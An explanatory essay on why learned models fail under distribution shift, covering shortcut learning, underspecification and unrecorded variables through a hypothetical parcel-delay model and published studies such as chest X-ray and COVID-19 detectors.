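# Why learned patterns and optimised proxies fail in new situations, and how this shows up in deployed AI

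## What it means for a learned pattern to fail in a new situation

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, credit scores, hospital risk alerts, driverless cars and chatbots all depend on it. A learned rule can do very well on the cases its developers checked and much worse on later ones, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the pattern the system learned, some the facts that nobody recorded, some the training target, and some the tests. Others expect the problem to fade as training data become broader.

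An imaginary delivery firm with several depots wants to know each morning which parcels will arrive late, so that staff can warn customers or find another van. It trains a model on its past parcels, and the model works. Then the firm opens a new depot, where the model's predictions are worse.

### Learning a rule from examples

For each past parcel the firm holds a record: weight, distance, hour of collection, weather, the code of the depot that handled it. These recorded facts are the input, written X. Beside them stands the answer, Y, which is "late" or "on time". A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns X into a prediction, in this case a probability of lateness. During training, a program runs a batch of past parcels through the formula, compares each prediction with what happened, and computes a penalty, the loss, which grows with the size of the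 error. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss and goes on to the next batch. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online textbook on deep learning, gives this average its usual name, empirical risk:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of parcels, f is the model and ℓ is the loss. The firm wants to minimise the true risk, which is the expected loss over all the parcels it will ever carry, but it does not have data on all of them. Instead, it minimises the average loss over the n parcels it has data on and hopes that this average stays close to the true risk.

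Optimising a score means repeatedly changing a model's parameters in whichever direction improves that score. Anything that doesn't affect the score has no influence on these changes. The score is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and optimising it hard can weaken its connection to that goal. This tendency is called Goodhart's law.

### What a held-out test can support

Before release, developers usually set aside a random part of their records, train the model on the rest, and test it on the held-out part. This catches a model that has only memorised its training parcels. But the held-out parcels come from the same depots, the same months and the same record-keeping as the others. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe a good held-out score as a kind of contract about average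 performance on future data from the training distribution, so it does not cover data from anywhere else.

The textbook describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected it from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and would have done so on held-out samples too, because students and patients differ in age, hormones, diet and much else. Those differences would not help a doctor tell which of two seventy-year-old men has the disease.

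Even with well-chosen data, many different rules can fit the same examples equally well. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not the individual values of β and D. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 a day. Pairs that fit the early counts identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

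The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, identical except for the random seed that sets the starting parameters. On held-out photographs, all 50 scored about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out score barely predicted how well it would do on the pixelated versions. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease showed a similar spread on images from a type of camera absent from training. A larger image model, first trained on a far bigger dataset, scored 55.5% on the pixelated photographs and varied less from copy to copy, but its copies still differed far more there than on the ordinary test.

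The usual score for models that rank cases by risk is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a late parcel, above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains these values for readers of medical images.

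### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(Y | X) is how often each answer goes with a given input. The kinds of shift differ in which of these changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | At the new depot |
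|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P_{train}(X) \neq P_{use}(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | More rural parcels, each as likely to be late as a rural parcel always was |
| Label shift | $P_{train}(Y) \neq P_{use}(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | More late parcels, with the same mix of weights and distances among them |
| Concept shift | $P_{train}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{use}(Y \mid X)$ | Often $P(X)$ | A parcel with the same record used to arrive on time and now arrives late |

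*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and now works at night. An example of label shift is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. The textbook illustrates concept shift with the names of soft drinks, since the right word for the same drink depends on where in the United States the speaker lives.

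The repairs differ too. Under covariate shift, the firm can reweight its old records, multiplying each by the ratio of its frequency at the new depot to its frequency at the old ones. If rural parcels go from 20% of the total to 60%, each old rural record counts three times and each city record counts half. The firm doesn't need to know which new parcels were late. The method fails when the new depot handles a kind of parcel that the old ones never did, because the ratio is then infinite. Under label shift, the firm can make a comparable correction by inferring the new share of late parcels from the model's average predictions and its known error pattern.

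Concept shift is harder to detect. In the textbook's example, every cat is suddenly called a dog and every dog a cat. The pictures look exactly as before, so no check on the inputs alone could reveal the change. Likewise, the firm could find nothing unusual about the parcels coming into its new depot, and its model could still be wrong.

Most real shifts are mixtures, and a drop in performance can be divided among the parts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the change in average loss into two parts, which come to

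$$\sum_x \big(P_{new}(x) - P_{old}(x)\big)\, L_{old}(x) \;+\; \sum_x P_{new}(x)\,\big(L_{new}(x) - L_{old}(x)\big)$$

where L(x) is the average loss on inputs of kind x, in the old setting or the new one. The first sum is the share due to covariate shift, and the second the share due to concept shift. Suppose the model misjudges 5% of city parcels and 20% of rural ones at the old depots, where 80% of parcels are for the city. Its overall error is 8%. At the new depot 60% are rural, and the error rates there are 10% and 25%, which makes 19% overall. Had only the mix changed, the error would have been 14%. So 6 of the 11 lost points come from the mix of parcels and 5 from a changed link between record and lateness. The comparison works only for kinds of parcel that both settings contain, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore counts errors on rare or unseen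 inputs separately.

Which part dominates depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), the inputs in image recognition usually shift while people go on labelling them the same way, whereas in tables of records the link between X and Y often changes because the tables leave out variables that matter. Parcel records are one such table. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) likewise reports, from earlier comparisons, that concept shift was the main source of lost performance across a wide range of real cases.

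The formulas describe only the effects of a shift, and one cause can have several effects. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that a change in an unrecorded factor that influences both X and Y can alter P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) all at once. For chatbots, even P(X) is hard to specify, because the next message depends on the user's choices, the model's own replies and the design of the interface. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution for such messages does not make future conversations follow it.

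### Why the parcel model might do worse

If the model's AUROC was 0.85 at the old depots and is 0.65 at the new one, the drop could have several quite different explanations.

The model may have learned to rely on the depot code. One of the old depots was short of vans and sent out most of the late parcels, so its code predicted lateness well, and the model could do well in training without learning much about vans and routes. The new depot's code wasn't in the training data, so the model has to rely on the little it did learn about them. A shortcut is a cue, like the depot code, that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer right.

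The cause could instead be roadworks. Two parcels with identical records leave on the same morning, and one is held up for three hours by a closed bridge. Roadworks are an unmeasured variable because the firm's records have no column for them, so no amount of fitting to those records can account for the delay.

The problem may also be the label the firm used for training, "scanned as delivered by the deadline". Drivers at the old depots, under pressure to meet the deadline, often scanned parcels while they were still in the van, so the model became good at predicting scans. Drivers at the new depot scan on the doorstep, so their scans depend on when parcels are actually delivered, which the model never learned to predict.

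Finally, the learned pattern may not have failed at all. The old depots call a parcel late if it misses the promised day, while the new depot calls it late if it misses the promised hour. Labelling the new parcels by the old rule brings the AUROC back to 0.85. In both this case and the roadworks case, the same record now has a different label, so a formula for concept shift can't distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires asking the depot manager how staff decide that a parcel is late.

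A fifth view holds that a model trained on enough depots would have none of these troubles. On this view, a code that means something at only one site would not help the model across two hundred, and a large enough collection would contain every scanning habit and every definition of "late", along with clues about the roads. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states a related formal result. If the training environments are varied enough, a method that requires one predictor to be best in all of them will keep only the features that cause the outcome. The result assumes that those causes are in the data, and in the roadworks example they are not.

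A larger training set is not necessarily more varied. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors of computer-generated speech, which tend to rely on the silences in a recording. Adding a second collection of training recordings made silence an even better predictor of the training labels, because silence was also correlated with the labels in the new collection.

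### Genuine and apparent failures

A learned pattern has genuinely failed to transfer if performance still drops when the old and new cases are measured in the same way. In an apparent failure, the test itself causes the drop, through a changed definition, wrong labels or a limit on the form of the answer. The firm could tell the two apart by labelling a few hundred parcels from the new depot using the old definition of "late".

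The choice of score can also mislead. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a medical risk model and moved it to patients who resembled one another more closely than the original group. The true link between X and Y was the same in both groups, yet the median AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 because similar patients are harder to rank. They calculated that the model would have scored about 0.89 in the new group if its probabilities were exactly right, so it did almost as well there as a correct model would. In another simulation, the link weakened but the AUROC stayed at 0.92. The new patients were more varied, which makes ranking easier, so the steady score hid the model's fault. A correct model would have reached 0.96.

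Whether a model counts as failing depends heavily on where it is meant to be used. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure at five Dutch hospitals, each time training on four and testing on the fifth. At four of the five, performance was worse than on held-out patients from the training hospitals. When they reweighted the test patients to match the training patients, the gap shrank or vanished at three of those four hospitals and stayed at the other.

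The disappearance of the three gaps is reassuring for the hospitals that supplied the training data, but less so for a hospital thinking of adopting the model, because errors were markedly higher everywhere for patients unlike those in the training data. Part of this increase may be unavoidable, because even a perfect model has a worse Brier score on patients at 30% risk than on patients at 2%. The Brier score, the error measure used here, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

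Lenders face the same problem when a credit score stops separating good borrowers from bad. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes checking first for a change in the mix of applicants, then for shifted inputs, and attributing whatever remains unexplained to a fault in the model. This method wrongly attributes the effects of any cause missing from the list to the model.

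When a model fails in a new setting, it is sometimes impossible to tell which of several causes was responsible. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease using data on 400 patients from a hospital in India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out patients, but between 0.48 and 0.58 on 97 patients in Boston, in what Eniolade calls a stress test. In Boston the disease was rarer (24% against 62.5%) and was defined by a laboratory threshold, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. Rarity alone cannot explain the fall, because AUROC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, which does not depend on how many there are of each. The filled-in values are a more likely cause, because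 the models' errors are roughly what one would see if they had rated nearly every Boston patient as ill. With only 23 sick patients in Boston, however, the data cannot show which cause was responsible.

Each of the five views can be right about different systems, and two can be right about the same one, so we need to find out which apply in each case. For example, if roadworks are delaying a firm's parcels, buying records from fifty more depots won't explain the delays if none of those depots records roadworks.

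## The view that models learn the wrong pattern

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that many well-known failures of neural networks have a single cause, which is that the networks learned shortcuts. The parcel model's use of the depot code is a similar case. Cows in training pictures usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. The language model BERT beat chance at picking the correct line of argument by looking for words such as "not", and fell back to chance once researchers removed such cues from the test.

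To give a simple example of a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and corner. At least three rules fit the training pictures: the shape, the corner, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would choose the shape, but nothing in the data favours it. The network learned a rule that worked on new pictures arranged like the training ones, but it was not the rule its developers wanted.

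The case for this view is strong because it explains how a system can score very well on a test and still fail in absurd ways. It also predicts that more data of the same kind will not help much, because cows usually stand on grass in large collections of photos too.

### Why training prefers the easy cue

The parcel firm's model shows how this happens. Suppose half of the parcels in the old records arrived late, most of them from the depot that was short of vans, which happens to have a high code number. The rule "a high code means late" is right for 95% of the old parcels, and a rule based on road distance is right for 80%. The new depot also has a high code, but the code is unrelated to its punctuality, and half of its parcels arrive late. The code rule predicts that all of them will be late, so it is right only 50% of the time, while the distance rule is still right 80% of the time.

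The loss in the table below is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for yes-or-no predictions. For each parcel it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The last row assumes that the two cues' errors are independent.

| Rule | Right at old depots | Average loss at old depots | Right at new depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Distance only | 80% | 0.50 | 80% |
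| Code only | 95% | 0.20 | 50% |
| Both, in the best combination for the old records | 95% | 0.16 | 50% |

Training lowers the loss at the old depots, so the model learns to rely on the code, either alone or with a small contribution from distance. The best combination weights each cue by its log-odds, which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the code and ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.4 for distance. The code's weight is larger, so the combined rule makes the same prediction as the code alone for every parcel. At the new depot, it is 30 points less accurate than the distance rule. It is also overconfident there: when the code suggests a parcel will be late and the distance suggests it will be on time, the model gives an 83% chance of lateness, but the true chance is 20%.

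Nothing penalises the model for using the code. The loss depends only on the prediction and the outcome, not on which column the prediction came from. A held-out test at the old depots makes the problem worse, because the code rule scores 15 points higher on it than the distance rule.

In this example the shortcut was the better predictor in training. Networks can also rely on an easy cue when a harder one predicts better, because of how they learn. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the current error, p − y, where y is 1 for a late parcel and 0 for a punctual one, multiplied by the signal that passes through that weight. The errors are large at first. An easy cue, such as "high means late", pushes the same weights in the same direction from the first batch, while a complicated cue, such as a distance that matters only at certain hours, pushes them in directions that partly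 cancel until several parts of the network work together. The network therefore learns the easy cue first. Once it predicts most cases confidently and correctly, the errors are close to zero, so further training changes the weights very little and the network learns little else.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) measured this effect in a classifier of toxic online comments. The easy cue worked for the majority of comments, and the training signal from them quickly vanished. The signal from the minority, where the cue failed, started high and then decayed too.

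Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how far this preference goes. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two answers. A simple cue needs one piece, while a harder cue, in which the two answers alternate in five or seven bands, needs four or six. When every cue predicted the answer perfectly, the networks relied only on the simplest one, even when 249 harder cues were available.

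Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue right only 95% of the time and left the harder ones perfect. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple cue and scored between 94% and 95% on test data. When the researchers deleted that cue, the same networks learned the harder ones and reached 100%, so they could learn the better rule but the easier one had stopped them. The researchers also proved that a small network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified version of the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined the bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

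These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to real ones. That conjecture also depends on a second hypothesis, that misleading cues tend to be simple. This is plausible for grass and depot codes, but a simple cue is often the right one, and other researchers have used the same preference for simple cues to explain why networks work as well as they do.

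### Equal scores, different rules

Two networks trained on the same data often make different mistakes, so training doesn't always choose the simplest cue. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways of ending up with a bad rule. In the first, the misleading cue improves the held-out score, as the depot code does, and every copy of the model should learn it. In the second, which they call underspecification, good and bad rules score equally well, and accidents such as the random starting point determine which of them the firm gets. The copies that scored alike on ordinary photographs and differently on pixelated ones are an example of underspecification.

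They also ran a stress test, a test aimed at one particular behaviour, on BERT. They trained it five times from scratch with different random seeds, then adapted each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. In the stress test, each model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model free of gender stereotypes would give the two pairs the same rating on average. The researchers measured how closely the differences between each model's ratings tracked the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and a model's ordinary score did little to predict it.

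Much simpler models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among near-duplicate genetic markers. All did about equally well on British patients, and their ranking on those patients was almost unrelated to their ranking on patients from other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

The two problems call for different responses. If several rules are equally accurate, developers can demand better behaviour without giving up ordinary accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues found signs that this is often possible. If the shortcut is the better predictor in the training data, dropping it lowers accuracy on such data, by 15 points in the parcel example, so a developer who looks only at the held-out score will keep it.

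A recent experiment suggests that chance affects whether a network comes to depend on a shortcut, even when the shortcut always gives the right answer. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and added one coloured pixel that always gave away the answer. In many runs, accuracy on pictures without the pixel eventually fell well behind accuracy on pictures with it, often after a long period in which both rose together. In other runs, no lasting gap appeared. Monin then used training records, such as the network's confidence over the previous 100 steps, to predict whether a gap would open within the next 200. The predictions were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 58% on a different type of network. They are too weak for a reliable alarm, but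 they show that training can leave traces of a shortcut before any outside test reveals it.

### The chest X-ray studies

The best-known evidence from real data comes from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

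Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, therefore scores 0.861 on the combined patients. Networks can easily learn such a rule. When the researchers trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each source. One clue, as Geirhos and colleagues note, was a metal token visible on the scans.

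To test whether the networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. When both sources had the same rate, the network did as well on patients from Indiana as on patients from the two sources. When one source's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on patients from those sources but no higher on patients from Indiana. It must therefore have used the source of the X-ray as a cue.

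However, the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 overstates how much ability the network lost, because most of the drop came from a home score that the shortcut had inflated. Among patients from a single source, identifying the source doesn't help, and the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its score in Indiana was no worse than these, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

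Networks trained at a single source give better evidence of a real loss in performance. The NIH network's score fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. However, different software produced the labels at the two sites, which may explain part of the drop.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt the kind of model that many groups published during the pandemic to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific articles and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. Every systematic difference between the two collections, in lettering, cropping or posture, therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia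 region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks, which might have had less capacity to pick up odd cues, showed the same gap. Because many patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs, the researchers also tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, so this difference in labelling does not explain the failure to transfer.

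They also found that a good score at an outside hospital doesn't prove that a model is free of shortcuts. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at either site. If more men than women had the disease at both sites, a model could pass the outside test by using sex as a cue, despite having learned little about lungs.

Later studies have looked for shortcuts in the data before attributing failures to the models. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a set of "shortcut detectives", networks that each look for one kind of cue. If a detective can separate sick from healthy patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists put together, and none in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three may still contain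 other kinds of shortcuts.

Careful data collection doesn't guarantee a stable score either. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUROC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 model on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period, so the fall could be due to a shortcut or to a change in the patients or the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* nevertheless names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few models fit for clinical use.

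### Showing that a model uses a shortcut

A drop in accuracy in a new place has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence of a shortcut. Changing only the suspected cue and seeing whether the output changes gives stronger evidence. The parcel firm could shuffle the depot codes among its old test parcels. The model's accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, while shuffling the distances would leave it at 95%. The firm would learn, before opening a new depot, that its model depends on the code.

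When Shah and colleagues ran this test on their networks, shuffling the simple cue cut accuracy from about 95% to 50%, and shuffling all the harder cues made no difference.

Changing an image takes more care, because any edit makes it a little strange, and that alone can change a network's output. DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped these markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. To check that the editing itself wasn't responsible, they also swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect.

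Rubio and colleagues applied the idea to detectors of computer-generated speech. They reasoned that changing the silent parts of a recording leaves the speech generator's traces intact, so a drop in performance must come from reliance on silence. Removing a band of frequencies is harder to interpret because it may also remove real evidence that the speech is fake. Adding four seconds of silence or noise to the recordings increased one detector's error cost more than fortyfold, from a very low starting point. Some of the increase may reflect unfamiliar input, because the added stretches were much longer than the pauses in the training data.

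The method works only if somebody first suspects the right cue. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that building realistic altered examples takes a lot of manual work and can miss subtle shortcuts. The test also shows only that a model uses a cue, so a person has to judge from knowledge of parcels or lungs whether the cue is legitimate. Researchers can test chatbots in a similar way, for instance with the car-wash question, in which the short distance suggests walking even though the car has to be at the car wash.

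### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove the cue, but this often fails because the model can infer it from other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, since the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Likewise, no one can remove the signs of which hospital took an X-ray when they are spread across the whole image.

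A second approach looks for cues that hold in several environments, such as different hospitals or seasons. One simple version takes a rule's average error and adds λ times the difference in its error between environments. Suppose the code rule is wrong for 2% of the parcels in the summer records and 8% in the winter ones, and the distance rule is wrong for 20% in both. The code rule then scores 5 + 6λ and the distance rule 20, so the method chooses the distance rule if λ is above 2.5. If the code rule is wrong for 5% of parcels in each season, the method can't reject it, because its penalty is then zero. Choosing λ is also difficult, because λ = 0 will always do best on held-out parcels from the old depots.

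This approach has worked in particular cases. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its output would not depend on whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. It did better at outside hospitals than a classifier trained in the ordinary way. The researchers knew which cue to remove. The method cannot work on data like the first COVID-19 collections, in which all the positive cases came from one source, because a model that discards everything about the source also discards the information it needs to identify positive cases.

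Methods that look for patterns stable across a handful of environments, without being told which shortcut to remove, have a poor record. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets that each span several environments. When they tuned every method with equal care, none consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. This shows that the methods were not a dependable way to get rid of shortcuts, not that shortcuts are harmless.

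Rebalancing uses knowledge of the cue directly. The firm could count each old parcel that breaks the code rule 19 times as heavily as one that follows it. The code would then be right for only 50% of the weighted records, while distance would still be right for 80%, so the model would learn to use distance. A related method, Group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, because a model can do well on average and still get one group wrong.

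Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, tested Group DRO on networks that outline a bird in a picture and label it as a land bird or a water bird. When background and bird type were unrelated in training, an ordinary network gave the wrong type to 5.7% of the bird's pixels. When background matched bird type in 95% of the training pictures, the error was 12.6%, and Group DRO only reduced it to 11.7%. With a second network design, Group DRO did slightly worse than ordinary training. Training on balanced pictures helped far more than using Group DRO on unbalanced ones. Balance may not be enough, though. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform worse on one group than another, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcuts, just because that group's examples are more complex for it.

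Generative classifiers change what the network learns. An ordinary classifier learns P(Y | X), the chance of each answer given the input. A generative classifier learns P(X | Y), what inputs look like for each answer, and then uses Bayes' rule to pick the answer that makes the input most likely:

$$P(Y \mid X) \propto P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Such a model can't rely on the depot code alone, because it also has to account for the weights, distances and weather of late parcels. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds on five standard tests, along with three methods designed to counter shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in percent on the hardest group or in the new environment. None of the methods received information about the misleading cue.

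| Test | Ordinary training | Best of the three corrective methods | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird, with misleading backgrounds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair, which the training data link to gender | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

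The generative classifier came first on all five, though on hair colour it barely beat a method that just balances the classes. On toxic comments, its accuracy in familiar conditions fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, a large loss for many uses. Li and colleagues also say these classifiers currently take an impractical amount of computing to use, especially for images, where the model must reconstruct the picture many times for each possible answer.

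Generative classifiers also have a bias, towards the cues that agree most consistently with the answer. This helps when the genuine cue is more reliable than the shortcut, as a bird's shape is more reliable than its background. When Li and colleagues made the genuine cue noisier in a simulation, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one in both familiar and new conditions. In the parcel firm's old records, the genuine cue, distance, is right only 80% of the time and the code 95%, so a generative classifier that learned both perfectly would still rely on the code and predict that every parcel at the new depot will be late.

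## The view that the deciding variable was never recorded

Suppose the parcel firm replaces its model with one that ignores the depot-code shortcut and makes the best possible use of weight, distance, hour and weather. The new model still can't account for a closed bridge, because no learning method can learn a fact that isn't in the data.

The best-known example comes from *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A table of his past Fridays gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But Glotz has broken a leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero. The table describes his habits correctly but doesn't record whether his leg is broken.

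### The best prediction from an incomplete record

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out the best that any formula can do in Meehl's setting. A formula has to give the same prediction, p, to everyone whose record is the same. Take all the people who share a record x, and let q be the fraction of them for whom the outcome happened. Their average Brier score, which is lower for better predictions, is

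$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 \;=\; (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero when p = q, so the best prediction is the average outcome among people with identical records. The second term remains however good the learner is. Recht notes that the same prediction is best under any other scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

That average hides whatever the record leaves out. If the outcome Y depends on the recorded facts X and on an unrecorded fact U, then

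$$P(Y=1 \mid x) \;=\; \sum_u P(Y=1 \mid x,u)\;P(u \mid x)$$

The first factor is the chance of the outcome when both facts are known. The second is how common each value of U is among cases with record x. A model trained on X alone learns only the sum.

In the parcel example, U is roadworks. Suppose that, among parcels with identical records, 5% arrive late when the road is clear and 85% when there are roadworks. At the old depots, 5% of routes have roadworks, so the model learns a lateness rate of 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 85% = 9%. At the new depot, half the routes have roadworks, and the true rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 85% = 45%. Roadworks delay a van as much as before, but they are more common. This is a concept shift because the firm did not record roadworks, and it would be an ordinary covariate shift if the firm had.

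| | Old depots | New depot |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with roadworks | 5% | 50% |
| Parcels that arrive late | 9% | 45% |
| Brier score, predicting 9% for every parcel | 0.082 | 0.377 |
| Brier score after retraining at that depot | 0.082 | 0.248 |
| Brier score if the model also receives the roadworks | 0.052 | 0.088 |

More parcels from the old depots don't help. The standard error of the firm's estimate falls from about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 parcels to about 0.03 points with a million, but the estimate gets closer to 9%, which is the wrong number for the new depot.

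Retraining the model at the new depot corrects its average prediction. But it now gives every parcel a 45% chance of being late, when half have a 5% chance and the other half 85%, so staff still don't know which customers to warn.

The frequency of U can also change over time at a single site. Recht reports that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the systems become outdated, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years.

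The argument is strongest when the recorded facts contain no information about U, because an unrecorded variable can sometimes be partly inferred from the recorded ones. If the firm logged the position of its vans every minute, a row of stationary vans would reveal the closed bridge, and P(u | x) would be close to 0 or 1 for each parcel.

### When the missing variable is the treatment

In the 1990s, a research project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

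The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. None of the 46 inputs in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed records the care a patient received.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care at once, 25% die if they stay at home, and about 11% of all pneumonia patients die. If every patient with asthma in the records got intensive care, the model learns a 5% death rate for them and ranks them as low-risk. A hospital that follows the model would send them home, where 25% would die.

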